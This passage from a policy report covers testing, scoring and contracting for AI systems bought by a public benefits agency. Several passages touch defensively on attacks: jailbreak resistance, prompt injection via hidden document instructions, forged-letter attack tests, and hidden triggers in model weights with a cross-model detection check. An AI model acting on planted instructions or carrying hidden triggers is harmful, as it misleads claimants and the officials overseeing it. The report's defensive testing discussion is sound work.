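The interval accounts for chance in which claims the agency drew. If *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of claims, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*. For A, that is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The agency can be fairly confident that A's error rate on all similar claims is between 2.3% and 3.7%.

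B's whole interval is above the pass mark, so chance is unlikely to explain its result. A's and C's intervals are both below it. If C had scored 4.5%, its interval would have been 3.6% to 5.4%, and the agency couldn't have been sure that C was good enough. The tender should specify in advance how the agency will handle such a result. One fair rule is to pass a bidder only if its whole interval is below the pass mark, and to give a second, larger test to any bidder whose interval crosses it.

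Both systems read the same claims, so the agency can compare A and C claim by claim, which can show a difference even though their intervals overlap. Suppose both got the same 30 claims wrong, A alone got another 30 wrong, and C alone got another 50 wrong. The 30 shared errors don't affect the difference between the systems. Based on the other 80, C's error rate is between about 0.1 and 1.9 points above A's. A is probably more accurate, though perhaps only slightly.

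### Small groups

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem for a minority. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 claims are in a minority language, and Bidder C gets eight of them wrong. That is a 4% error rate, the same as on the other 1,800 claims, so C's sales team will say the system treats both groups equally.

The agency can't certify that. With 200 claims, the margin of error is about 2.7 points either way, so the true error rate for minority-language claims could be anywhere from 1.3% to 6.7%. These claimants could be getting better service than everyone else, or they could be facing an error rate well above the pass mark. The comparison between the groups is even less certain, since a real difference of almost three points in either direction could easily produce these equal scores.

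Halving the interval takes four times as many claims. To estimate a 4% error rate to within one percentage point, the agency would need about 1,500 minority-language claims. It should therefore take extra claims from small groups, going back several years or borrowing from neighbouring agencies if necessary, and weight the results so that the extra claims don't distort the overall error rate.

If there aren't enough minority-language claims to test, the agency can translate the same claims into both languages and see how often the system's suggestion changes. A small sample is more informative this way because each claim is compared with its own translation. But clean translations won't reveal problems with handwriting, dialect or an unfamiliar kind of payslip. The agency should report the remaining uncertainty and have a caseworker decide minority-language claims without the system's suggestion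 until real use has provided enough cases.

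## Scoring bids so that national preference does not outweigh safety

The tests give the benefits agency an error rate for each system, but to choose a winner it has to combine those rates with price and its other criteria. Most buyers add up points for each award criterion and give the contract to the bidder with the highest total. Extra points for domestic features or a price preference can put a worse system first, and the published weights don't always show how easily this can happen.

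### The Commission's Sovereignty Score

In the European Commission's €180 million cloud tender, the Sovereignty Score counted towards the quality marks of every bid that had reached the minimum SEAL levels. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) assigns a weight to each of its eight objectives.

| Objective | Weight | Examples of what earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | EU decision-makers, financing, investment and jobs |
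| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Little exposure to foreign laws |
| Data and AI | 10% | Customer holds the keys; AI developed under EU control |
| Operational | 15% | EU staff can run the service without foreign vendors |
| Supply chain | 20% | Hardware and software made in the EU |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards and open-source software |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Certificates; security teams under EU jurisdiction |
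| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Efficient, low-carbon data centres |

For each objective, the buyer divides the points a bid earned by the maximum available, multiplies the result by the weight, and then adds up the eight results:

Sovereignty Score = Σ (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

A provider with half marks on security and compliance and full marks on everything else would score 95 out of 100. With half marks on the supply chain instead, it would score 90. A provider can therefore make up for losing half the security and compliance marks by gaining a quarter of the supply chain marks.

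Even the 10% for security partly rewards having security teams that work exclusively under EU jurisdiction, so a provider with specialists on three continents could detect attacks sooner and still score lower. The strategic objective also mixes protection with industrial policy, because it covers jobs and investment as well as the ability to keep a service running when someone abroad orders it shut down.

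The European Commission explains that the weights take account of "significant safeguards" already in the tender for security and legal jurisdiction. This is a good reason for a low weight, because if every remaining bid has passed strict security checks, many extra points would mostly reward the same thing twice. But the reason applies only to a tender with those checks. A town that copied the weights without the checks would treat security as half as important as the origin of the parts.

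Other public bodies are likely to copy the framework, because the European Commission has published a guide and a calculator for them. The Commission's news article, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), reports 48 criteria behind the score, whereas its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* reports 43 questions. Nine of the questions concern only the companies involved. Bidders answer another 19 separately for every technical layer, such as computing, storage and networking, so that a European company name can't conceal a foreign dependency in one layer.

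Under the guidance, buyers can change the marks for each answer, but the minimum levels take precedence over the score. A pass mark for safety should also take precedence over the score.

The European Commission also lists two lessons from the tender: the highest SEAL level isn't realistic today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware, and relying on bidders' own declarations meant "significant effort" for the officials who had to evaluate them. The second lesson supports the earlier inference that sovereignty checks use up scarce staff time, though it doesn't prove that anyone neglected a safety test.

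### CADA's "Union added value"

Article 32 of CADA, "Union added value", would require buyers to award points for European features when purchasing "innovative" cloud services and AI systems. Besides European hardware and technology, buyers would reward bidders for strengthening the EU's digital supply chain and for innovating in ways that make supply more secure. If European hardware isn't feasible, hardware from a foreign country that helps to secure supply can also count.

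The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the affected purchases as not off-the-shelf, standardised or commercially available. A ready-made assistant might therefore be exempt, but one that a supplier builds around the agency's own claims probably wouldn't be.

The buyer would have to publish the criteria in advance and link them to the subject of the contract. The criteria would also have to be "ancillary and not decisive". In a recital, the European Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%, so that technical and financial criteria still carry the most weight.

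Eubelius objects that even 15 points can decide an award, because a buyer can't predict how far apart the bids will be on price and quality. That makes "not decisive" hard to apply. Taken literally, it means that the points may never change who wins, so they could only break ties. The suggested ceiling makes sense only if the phrase means that the weight should be small, in which case the points will sometimes decide the contract.

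A buyer who finds European systems less accurate couldn't drop the added-value criterion, because CADA's exceptions for missing alternatives and disproportionate cost apply to the assurance levels, not to this criterion. However, Article 32 sets no minimum weight, and the 15 points are a suggested maximum, so an agency could apparently comply by giving the criterion three points.

### How the preference changes the winner

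Suppose the benefits agency follows the Commission's suggestion and offers 40 points for price, 65 for quality and safety, and 15 for Union added value. It scores price as 40 × reference price ÷ bid price, with a published reference price of €5.1 million. The bid price is €6 million for A and B and €6.18 million for C.

| | Price (40) | Quality and safety (65) | Added value (15) | Total (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
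| Bidder A: foreign model and cloud | 34 | 52 | 2 | 88 |
| Bidder B: domestic model | 34 | 40 | 15 | 89 |
| Bidder C: domestic operator, foreign open-weight model | 33 | 48 | 6 | 87 |

B wins by one point, although its price is the same as A's and it scores 12 points lower on quality and safety. In the agency's test, B's system made 7 wrong suggestions per 100 claims, compared with 3 for A's.

This can happen even though quality and safety carry more than four times the weight of added value, because a criterion affects the ranking only through the differences between bids. A and B are 12 points apart on quality and safety, out of a possible 65, and 13 apart on added value, out of a possible 15. The lower-weighted criterion can have the larger effect because competent bidders often get similar quality marks, while a domestic firm and a foreign one can easily score at opposite ends of a scale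 for European content.

The general rule follows from the addition. Let *P* be a bid's preference points and *R* its points for everything else. A preferred bid B overtakes a better bid A when

*P*<sub>B</sub> − *P*<sub>A</sub> > *R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>

A preference reverses a ranking when the gap in preference points is larger than the gap on everything else. Here B leads by 13 preference points and A leads by 12 points on everything else, so B wins. A ceiling of 15 preference points can only overturn leads of less than 15. If the ceiling were 13 and each bidder earned the same proportion of the marks, B's preference advantage would shrink to 11.3 points and A would win. The contract therefore depends on whether officials set the ceiling at 13 or 15, a choice they may have made without much thought.

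A pass mark prevents this result. The agency had announced that it would reject any system that got more than 5% of claims wrong, so B is excluded regardless of how European it is. A then wins with 88 points to C's 87, because its five-point lead on price and quality together outweighs C's four-point lead on added value.

If the agency also excludes suppliers under foreign control, A is disqualified too and C wins. This result is much easier to defend than a win for B because C passed the safety test. C's system makes about one more wrong suggestion per 100 claims than A's. The agency can weigh those extra errors against the protection from foreign orders, and claimants can see what it chose. The pass mark limits how much worse the winner can be, though it can't establish whether the exclusion was worth it.

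### Price preferences in China and Canada

In September 2025, China's State Council issued a notice on domestic products that took effect on 1 January 2026. When domestic and foreign products compete for a public contract, the buyer deducts 20% from the price of the domestic product before comparing bids, but still pays the full price. A domestic product priced 25% higher than a foreign one therefore ties with it on price, since 80% of 125 is 100.

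A product counts as domestic if it is made in China. The government is gradually adding requirements for particular products, such as a minimum share of Chinese components by cost. Ownership doesn't matter, so products from a foreign company's Chinese factory can qualify. If a supplier offers several products together, the deduction applies to all of them once domestic products make up 80% of their total cost. The notice deals with goods, so in an AI contract it fits the servers much better than a model the supplier runs as an online service.

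To compare the size of the two preferences, suppose the benefits agency replaced its added value points with a 20% deduction for B and C. Chinese buyers normally give the lowest price full marks and higher prices proportionally fewer, so the example does the same.

| | Price used for scoring | Price (40) | Quality and safety (65) | Total (105) | Total without the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
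| Bidder A | €6.00 million | 32.0 | 52 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Bidder B | €4.80 million | 40.0 | 40 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Bidder C | €4.94 million | 38.8 | 48 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

The deduction lowers A's score by eight points, which puts C first but isn't enough for B to win. With these weights, the criterion that the Commission calls ancillary helps B more than China's price preference would. The comparison slightly understates how much China favours domestic technology, because the deduction has a larger effect when price carries more weight, and China also uses other measures, including lists of approved processors and operating systems.

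One advantage of a price preference over points is that everyone can see its limit. A minister who approves a 20% deduction knows that the state may pay up to 25% more for a product of equal quality. Points can hide a premium that few ministers would approve if the rule stated it. On the agency's original scale, if A and B had been equally good, B's 13 extra points would have let it charge €9.7 million against A's €6 million, or 62% more, and still tie.

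Under Canada's Buy Canadian policy, in force since 16 December 2025, federal departments are to give priority to Canadian suppliers and Canadian content in strategic purchases worth at least C$25 million, within the limits of trade agreements. The government planned to lower the threshold to C$5 million. A small AI pilot would fall below either threshold, so a department could see how a system performs before origin affects the decision. CADA's criterion, by contrast, would apply to purchases of any value.

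Canadian tenders outside the trade agreements have also long used a clause that handles safety well. If at least two unaffiliated bidders certify that their offer is Canadian, usually meaning that Canadian goods or services make up at least 80% of the price, only certified bids can win. But those bids must also meet every mandatory requirement, and if fewer than two do, the competition reopens to everyone.

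In the agency's case, the two domestic bids, B and C, would at first exclude A. Once B missed the pass mark, C would be the only domestic bid left, so A would be readmitted and would beat C on price and quality. The clause protects domestic firms only while they offer a choice of acceptable products. It works only if the safety test is mandatory, because a system that just loses points for errors still counts as acceptable.

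### What preferences have cost in other markets

Economists have studied local preferences mainly in construction and other traditional purchases. In *Are Bid Preferences Benign?* (2007), Justin Marion compared Californian highway contracts. On projects with only state money, small businesses based in California received a 5% price preference, while projects with federal money had none. The state paid 3.8% more where the preference applied, mostly because larger firms with lower costs bid less often.

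Preston McAfee and John McMillan showed in a theoretical paper in 1989 that a modest preference for domestic firms can save the government money if those firms have higher costs. Foreign firms know that the preference will make domestic bids look cheaper, so they cut their own prices to compete. Jun Nakabayashi (2013) found a related benefit in Japanese public construction, where governments reserve some contracts for small and medium-sized firms. In his model, about 40% of those firms would leave the market without the reserved contracts, and the loss of competition would cost the government more than it saved by using more efficient builders.

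The form of the preference also matters. Susan Athey, Dominic Coey and Jonathan Levin (2013) studied US Forest Service timber auctions, some of which only small businesses could enter. They estimated that excluding larger firms substantially reduced both revenue and efficiency, while a subsidy for small bidders would have raised revenue at little cost to efficiency. The Forest Service was selling rather than buying, but the finding probably applies to procurement too. An agency that wants to help domestic firms should first consider a small scoring advantage, and reserve exclusion for dangers that scoring can't address.

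*The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini et al., 2024) uses a model of the US economy to estimate that federal Buy American restrictions on finished goods created up to 100,000 jobs, at a cost of $111,500 to $137,700 each. It also estimates that tighter rules on foreign components would create fewer jobs, at $154,000 to $237,800 each. CADA's points for European hardware resemble the component rules, and Europe would start from a much weaker position in chips than the US.

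There is less evidence on quality. Rodrigo Carril, Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Michael Walker (2022) studied a rule that makes US defence buyers advertise contracts above a certain value. Advertising attracted more bidders and lowered prices, but it also led to more delays and cost overruns. This gives some support to officials who prefer suppliers they know, since wider competition can let in cheap, unreliable firms. But familiar suppliers aren't necessarily domestic, and the study didn't test a preference for domestic suppliers.

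These studies cover roads, timber, buildings and defence supplies, not AI. In those areas a buyer can often specify what it wants, and an inspector can measure whether it got it. I know of no study that compares the error rates of AI systems bought with and without a national preference. The highway result may understate the problem for AI, because California could usually find another builder, whereas an agency with three bidders may lose the only one whose system works well. It may also overstate the problem, because software companies can supply one more customer at little extra cost and so have less reason to stay away. A government that introduces added value points should collect the test results of winning and losing bids, so that researchers can measure how the points affect error rates.

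### CADA's impact assessment

The European Commission's impact assessment deals mostly with cloud services, but its price figures are useful. Published estimates put the list prices of sovereign cloud services from American companies 10% to 30% above those of ordinary ones. The Commission found an average difference of 15% for six Amazon services in January 2026. In real tenders, which it saw in confidence, the difference ranged from 12% more to 10% less for the same level of sovereignty. Competition evidently removes much of the list-price premium, and some European providers say that sovereignty needn't cost extra.

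A bidder whose price was 12% higher would lose about 3.6 points on the benefits agency's scale, and could recover them with a quarter of the added value marks. The fifteen points for added value are therefore far more than European providers would need to offset the price differences that the Commission observed.

The Commission expects that, over ten years, its preferred cloud measures will cost public authorities €4 billion to €18 billion and save them €21 billion to €61 billion. Most of the cost comes from moving critical applications to other providers. The Commission estimates that moving one medium-sized application would take 400 days of work and €200,000. An agency moving an AI system would also have to pay for new safety tests.

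The savings have little to do with preferring European suppliers. Much of the total comes from joint purchasing, which the Commission assumes will grow from 2% to 20% of public cloud and AI buying, with discounts of 20% to 40% by the end of the period. Other savings come from sharing spare computing capacity and using more open-source software. Governments could do all three without awarding any points for a bidder's origin, so the totals are almost no help in judging whether added value points are worth having.

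The assessment mentions that standard award criteria would save one to three working days per bid. Its mandatory criteria apply only to services for which the EU has been found dependent on foreign supply, whereas Article 32 of the proposal covers all innovative cloud services and AI systems.

The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) records that the board, the Commission's internal quality controller, rejected the assessment twice before accepting it. In its first verdict, the board called the ratio of benefits to costs "not plausible" and asked for more analysis of unintended consequences, including for cybersecurity. In its second, it found that the benefits appeared overestimated and that arbitrary assumptions, including the price premium for sovereignty, seemed to drive the results. It concluded that the assessment did not adequately inform decision-making.

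The third opinion, on 8 May 2026, was positive and noted improvements to the policy options and the analysis of their effects, but the board still asked how public buyers should use and assess the non-price criteria. Less than a month later, the Commission proposed making those criteria compulsory, and Article 32 leaves most of the answer to each buyer. The board had also asked whether the Commission's forecast of demand for each assurance level was representative. The forecast, which puts 70% of uses at level 1, is based on discussions with three public authorities.

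A positive opinion means only that the board considered the analysis good enough to proceed, not that it found the criteria effective, let alone safe for claimants. The financial figures cover items such as staff time, audits, migration and discounts, but not wrongly refused claims.

### Choosing the weight

The benefits agency can choose a weight for added value by asking how many extra errors it would accept in exchange for a fully European bid. A has an error rate of 3%, compared with 4% for C, and scores four points higher on quality and safety. If the difference in error rates accounts for all four points, each percentage point of error is worth four quality points. Fifteen points for added value could then offset 3.75 percentage points, or 3,750 more wrong suggestions per 100,000 claims. The pass mark would limit the error rate to 5%, but the winning system could still make 2,000 more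 wrong suggestions per 100,000 claims than A.

With three points for added value, a preference could offset at most 0.75 percentage points, or 750 wrong suggestions. A would then get 0.4 points for added value, B 3 and C 1.2, and A would beat C by more than four points overall. If the minister thinks 750 is too many, the agency can offer one point instead. If the minister wants the full 15, the agency can include the figure of 2,000 in the note it submits for signature.

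The agency should also reject unsafe bids before it calculates any points, including those for price. This matters most when price points depend on the lowest bid. Suppose A bids €6 million, a safe domestic rival bids €8 million, and a third company bids €3 million for a system that fails the test. If the failed bid is included, A gets 20 points for price and the domestic rival gets 15. If it is excluded, they get 40 and 30. Including the unsafe bid therefore cuts A's lead from 10 points to 5, which a few points for origin could then eliminate.

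Before publishing the tender, officials can test the formula on a dozen invented sets of bids, including close contests and a domestic bid that barely passes. This takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet. If the preference changes the winner in half of the sets, its weight is too high for a legally ancillary criterion, and the agency can still lower it. After bids arrive, the agency must apply the published weights.

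The agency should then calculate the real ranking twice, with and without the points for origin, and keep both versions on file. If the winner is the same, the preference did not affect claimants under this contract. If the winner changes, the difference between the two systems' test results is the effect of the preference, which the agency can report in wrong suggestions per year as well as in euros.

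## Contract terms and supply arrangements that serve both aims

In the scoring example, each bid was a fixed package, but an agency can often get more safety and more independence by changing who runs the model or by buying a second system as a backup. Governments tried four such arrangements in 2025 and 2026.

### An open-weight model on domestic machines

Austria's federal computing centre, the Bundesrechenzentrum (BRZ), hosts language models that ministries can connect to their own software. According to the Austrian government's *Public AI Initiative zur Modernisierung der Verwaltung* (2026), a cabinet paper, the service uses European models and can add others if ministries need them. Ministries may also use AI in the cloud, but only for data that no law or contract requires them to keep secret. In June, a state secretary told the Austrian Parliament (2026) that the service had been running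 since the start of the year. Civil servants reach an assistant called GovGPT through a federal portal, according to Digital Austria (2026), the government's digital programme. *Austria Rolls Out GovGPT AI Platform Using Mistral and Open WebUI* (2026), a blog post by 0dev, reports that GovGPT runs on open-weight models from France's Mistral and could serve up to 250,000 people.

If BRZ holds its own copy of a model, nobody abroad can switch that copy off, and sensitive files can stay on state machines. The loss in capability depends on the task. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus, the openly documented Swiss model, to translate documents in its own data centre. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, staff may also use online tools such as DeepL but must remove private details by hand where necessary, a step the local tool makes unnecessary. People make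 mistakes when they anonymise documents by hand, so in Ticino the sovereign option is probably also the safer one.

In Austria, BRZ's shared service has central procedures for security, quality checks and the release of new versions. Each ministry remains responsible for its content and decisions, and for the design of the applications it builds on the service. This division is sensible, but BRZ can check that a new model runs and resists common attacks without finding out whether it misreads payslips. A ministry that assumes BRZ has checked everything may not discover such errors until claimants report them.

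The cabinet paper also favors flexible terms of use over a blanket right to opt out, because the shared service needs paying users. That is understandable, but a ministry should be free to leave if its own tests show that another model does better.

### The safety work that open weights bring

If a buyer has downloaded a model's open weights, an order like the one that suspended Fable 5 could only stop it from getting new versions. But the buyer would not get the people who filter requests, watch for attacks and fix faults, whom customers of a closed service pay for.

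The buyer has to build the filters. DS-920, the guideline on buying generative AI from Japan's Digital Agency (2026), lists six defenses against instructions hidden in documents: training the model to resist them, careful standing instructions, checks on what users type, on the documents the model reads and on its output, and limits on what the model may access. It recommends combining several because one alone may fail. Filters matter a great deal for models like Mistral Large 3, which resisted hardly any of the jailbreak attempts described earlier.

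Someone also has to handle updates. The software that runs a model can have security holes that need patching even if the model never changes. When the developer publishes a better version, the buyer has to test and install it. DS-920 tells officials to check quality, bias and security before a major model update reaches users. Officials who build a system themselves also take on the duties of a developer.

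All this takes specialists. Bundesrechenzentrum's *AIDL2026* (2026) is a call for tenders from outside firms for data science, AI engineering and MLOps (running and monitoring models). If even a national computing centre needs this help, a small agency is unlikely to manage alone.

Attack testing is harder too, because attackers can download the same model and practise on their own machines, where no supplier will notice, so the buyer regularly needs new test attacks.

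The hardest problem is a flaw hidden in the weights. A buyer can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published, which shows that nobody altered the file on the way but not that the original was harmless. Open training data helps a little. EPFL points out that it was only partly available for Ticino's previous model, Mixtral. Apertus's training data is open but would be hard to check in full, because it runs to 15 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder.

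*Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes another check that the guideline suggests, in which a buyer looks for false statements by giving the same factual test material to a second model and comparing the answers. The benefits agency could look for hidden triggers the same way, by sending one claim in 50 through an unrelated model. A trigger in one model is unlikely to exist in the other, so a disagreement could reveal one, and a caseworker would examine each disagreement. The check would miss most triggers that appear in only a handful of claims, so the agency should also limit the possible damage by letting the assistant suggest decisions but never make payments.

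If Bidder C runs the model, C can do most of this work, provided the contract requires it. A contract that covers only hosting could leave nobody responsible for it.

### Foreign technology run by a domestic operator

S3NS, the French company that runs Google's cloud software, shows that a domestic operator can pass a strict sovereignty test with foreign technology. For AI models, the arrangement is often weaker. Polimill, a Japanese company, sells local governments an assistant called QommonsAI. According to AI News NQ Analysis' *Polimill's Generative AI "QommonsAI" for Public Sector Adopts Azure OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the company's announcement, QommonsAI offers OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to about 800 municipalities and 300,000 officials from a Japanese region of Microsoft's Azure cloud.

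The municipalities get a leading model and a Japanese company, Polimill, that they can hold accountable. But Microsoft still runs the model, so an American order to Microsoft could cut off their access, which would not be possible if Polimill held its own copy.

As in Europe, local processing can also mean using an older model. *Can You Actually Run an LLM Inside Japan?* (Hamamoto, 2026) found that the newer a model is, the less likely a customer can keep its processing in Japan.

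Patching Polimill's assistant involves three companies, because OpenAI develops the model, Microsoft runs it, and Polimill builds the product. If the assistant invents a rule about parking permits, Polimill can change its own instructions or filters but can't retrain GPT-5.4. A buyer should make the domestic operator responsible for the whole service and require it to pass on every notice from the model's developer and host within a day. The buyer still has to test the finished product.

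### A leading foreign model with a domestic fallback

Japan's central government has most of this arrangement in place in GENAI, its AI platform for civil servants. The Digital Agency (2026) told an advisory board that in November 2025 its staff could choose between Amazon's Nova Lite and two of Anthropic's Claude models. The platform has since added domestic models. Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial of models from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks on SAKURA Cloud, the only domestic service in the government's cloud programme. From September to November 2026, officials were to compare answers without knowing which model produced them. The foreign models in the comparison include Claude and Nova, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026).

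Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) describes how the agency also tested domestic models before admitting them. Applicants had to submit benchmark results against leading foreign models and explain how they address invented facts, bias and harmful output. They then faced a live test of 50 unseen questions, including one about a nonexistent treaty to check whether the model would invent its contents. The chosen companies provide their models free for the trial year, and from fiscal 2027 the agency plans to pay for those that perform well.

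The agency is right to test models before paying for them, and other governments should do the same, but its tests have weaknesses. Each company got different questions, so the scores are hard to compare. The agency warned that it might reject models below "a certain standard" but didn't publish a threshold. In the blind trial, officials choose the answer they prefer, so a well-written but wrong answer can win. The trial as announced doesn't include a day with the foreign models switched off, so it won't show whether the domestic ones could take over.

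Under this arrangement, the benefits agency would normally use Bidder A's system and keep Bidder C's ready. In the earlier example, a twelve-day suspension without a fallback left a backlog of 18,000 claims. With C's system, staff could process all 48,000 claims that arrived in those days, though C's system would make about 480 more wrong suggestions than A's would have. Avoiding the backlog is worth those extra errors, and claimants keep the better system for the rest of the year.

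The agency would have to pay C to stand by and test both systems. It should also reserve computing capacity, since an order that stopped A's model would send many other agencies looking for a replacement on the same day. The fallback does not prevent compelled access, so A should still receive only claims from which the agency can reliably remove identities.

### Grants and shared computing in place of a preference

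A government that wants a domestic AI industry can also fund it directly and let agencies buy the best system. Switzerland developed Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The Decoder reports that the first version, released in 2025, generally trailed the leading open-weight models. A purchasing preference might have pushed agencies to use it anyway. Because Switzerland funded the research rather than favoring the model in purchasing, the canton of Ticino could adopt it for a task that suited it. *Apertus 1.5* reports that researchers have built medical models on the first version and that a Basel newsroom uses it to prepare local political news.

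Research funding doesn't guarantee customers. A year after Apertus was released, the Swiss digital agency Liip described it as a foundation for other products and reported remaining doubts about how much it was being used in practice. Governments can help by paying for trials of models as well as their training. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications chose four demonstration projects from 16 applications in 2026. In one of them, Polimill will evaluate PLaMo, a Japanese model, in five municipalities. If PLaMo does well, it could become a fallback for GPT-5.4, and a poor result would do little damage.

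Shared computing doesn't always produce a fully domestic model. SAKURA internet led a project on ABCI 3.0, a Japanese public supercomputer, to build medical models that hospitals can use without sending patient data outside. Some of these models build on the weights of China's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The use of foreign weights should concern hospitals worried about hidden triggers, even if it may not matter for confidentiality.

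Grants don't reduce accuracy for claimants, but they don't protect the current contract. If A's model becomes unavailable next month, even a promising grant-funded research project won't be able to process claims in its place.

| Arrangement for the benefits agency | If a foreign supplier withdraws | Wrong suggestions per 100 claims | Who patches and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's open-weight model on domestic machines | Service continues | 4 | C patches; C and the agency test |
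| A's model run by a domestic operator | Continues only if the operator holds a copy | 3 if the version is identical | Operator patches with the developer's help; agency tests |
| A's service with C as fallback | Agency switches to C | 3 normally, 4 during an outage | A and C patch their own systems; agency tests both |
| A's service, plus a research grant | Service stops | 3 | A patches; agency tests; grant-giver evaluates the research |

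The fallback is the best choice if the agency can remove identities from most claims. If it can't, C's system on domestic machines would keep the records safer and still passes the accuracy test. The government can fund research in either case.

### What the EU's model clauses cover

All four arrangements depend on what the supplier must do after it wins the contract. The European Commission's model clauses for high-risk AI, a useful start, require the supplier to keep logs throughout the contract and hand them over at the end. If the system stops complying, the supplier must correct it immediately and inform the buyer. It must also return the buyer's data on request, in a common file format that the buyer chooses. Auditors may visit the supplier's premises and interview staff, and the buyer may publish their conclusions. The buyer reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit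 finds a failure.

However, the clauses let the supplier decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. "Delivery" takes place when the supplier announces that the system meets the agreed conditions. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the clauses don't cover acceptance, so the agency has to add its own acceptance test.

Another gap is that an update requires a new conformity assessment only if it is a "Substantial Modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A supplier that believes its new model still complies could install it without a notice period. Outside an audit, the buyer has no explicit right to send test claims to the live system. Real-time access to logs is optional, and no one has to rehearse a switch to another supplier.

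The latest revision, in 2025, did little to fix this. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the changes very minor and finds the official commentary of little help in fitting the clauses into a full contract.

Japan's DS-920 deals better with change. Its checklist normally requires suppliers to identify the exact model version and to design systems so that buyers can move elsewhere. It is more cautious about accuracy, and Hamamoto quotes its warning that suppliers may be unable to guarantee a minimum accuracy and that buyers may do better to contract for technical help with improvements. Such help may be enough for a tool that searches old memos. A benefits agency needs a minimum accuracy figure, even if the supplier won't guarantee that the model will always meet it, and the contract can specify what happens when the model falls short.

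### Terms and thresholds for the benefits agency

| Term | Sample threshold | If the supplier misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Live testing | At most 38 wrong suggestions in 1,000 fresh claims each quarter | 39 to 65: larger test. 66 or more: return to the last version that passed |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice; old version available for another 90 days | Agency may refuse the change |
| Urgent security fixes | Notice within 24 hours; agency tests within two working days | Caseworkers decide without suggestions until the test |
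| Incidents | First report within 24 hours; full report within ten working days | Lower payment; termination after repeated delays |
| Bias | Changing the name alters at most five more suggestions in 500 than resubmitting the same claim | Supplier corrects it; caseworkers decide affected claims alone |
| Attacks | None of 300 new forged letters changes a suggestion | Supplier fixes the fault and faces 300 different letters |
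| Exit | Complete export within ten working days, at a fixed price | Agency withholds the final payment |
| Switching | Twice a year, the fallback starts within one working day and handles 4,000 claims | Supplier repeats the drill within a month at its own expense |

GSA's right to run secret tests on live systems is a good model for the first row. The numbers in that row come from the 5% pass mark and the formula used in the bidders' test. With 38 mistakes in 1,000 claims, the 95% interval runs from 2.6% to just under 5%, so the agency can be fairly confident that the system still passes. With 66 mistakes, the interval starts just above 5%, and the system has almost certainly got worse. If the count falls between 38 and 66, the agency needs to test more claims.

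Bidder A, with a true error rate of 3%, would face an unnecessary second test about once every 16 quarters. Bidder C, at 4%, would face one in more than half of all quarters. A system close to the pass mark therefore costs more to supervise, and the agency should allow for that when it compares prices.

The contract should define "change" broadly, so that the agency receives notice of new models and of changes to filters, standing instructions, hosting and compression. A clause limited to new models would not have covered the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the suspension.

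The bias test submits each claim twice unchanged and once with a different name. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so without the repeated claim the agency might mistake random variation for prejudice. The agency should also compare overturned refusals across real groups of claimants, because changing the name won't reveal every kind of bias.

A cloud supplier's sovereignty grade can change too. Under CADA as the European Commission proposed it, a supplier wouldn't have to tell its customers about the changes it reports to its auditor and the national authority, so customers might learn of a lost grade only from the public list. The agency should require the supplier to send it a copy of each report on the same day.

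Singh and Warso recommend that suppliers of complex services prove during bidding that they can transfer a system to a competitor. Each bidder could export the 200 practice claims with its instructions and logs, and another company could try to load them. A failed export at this stage wastes an afternoon, but one in the last month of a contract could stop benefit payments.

A small domestic firm may find these terms harder to meet than a large foreign one. The agency can pay separately for drills and tests, or share their cost with other agencies. Berlin has made sharing easier by publishing the code of its own assistant, according to CityLAB Berlin's *BärGPT*. Waiving the tests for small firms would leave claimants to bear the harm from any faults that testing would have caught.

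### How failure shows

A sovereignty label often rests on the supplier's own word. Polimill's announcement promised "data sovereignty", but a buyer concerned about foreign orders would still need to ask about Microsoft's role. The Austrian state secretary described BRZ's infrastructure as entirely in Austrian hands. That may well be true of the machines, but the models are French. Officials should ask who could read the files, who could stop the service and who checked the answers. If the only evidence is a form that the supplier filled in, the answers are still unverified.

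Safety labels have the same weakness. When the first version of the EU's model clauses appeared in 2023, Sanchez-Graells warned that letting providers assess their own risk class would tempt buyers to choose the lighter clauses. An agency that labels its benefits assistant "administrative support" should have to explain why.

A fallback that exists only on paper is easy to detect because nobody can say when it last processed a full day's claims. Other signs are expired passwords, outdated instructions, or a drill that used 20 claims when the agency receives 4,000. The agency should hold at least one drill a year without warning caseworkers.

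A tender that postpones safety tests has a blank accuracy annex or a provision for the parties to agree on thresholds after award. The EU's clauses allow this because they require testing only before delivery. The agency should treat a blank annex as a reason not to publish the tender.

A temporary waiver becomes permanent when officials renew it each year using the same wording and nobody looks for a new supplier because the old one works. CADA would let a buyer depart from the assurance levels "on an exceptional basis", but the proposed text sets no end date for an exception and doesn't require the buyer to record how a decision affects safety.

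### A waiver procedure

The benefits agency should use the same procedure whether it waives a sovereignty condition to buy a safer system or waives a safety threshold to keep a domestic one. It should also fill in the same record when it follows a sovereignty rule that excludes the safest bid, because claimants still get a less safe system even though nothing was waived.

1. The project team names the rule, the supplier and the exact use that the waiver covers.
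2. Testers run the proposed system and the best alternative on the same claims. They record the difference in error rates, with its interval, and the results for each group of claimants.
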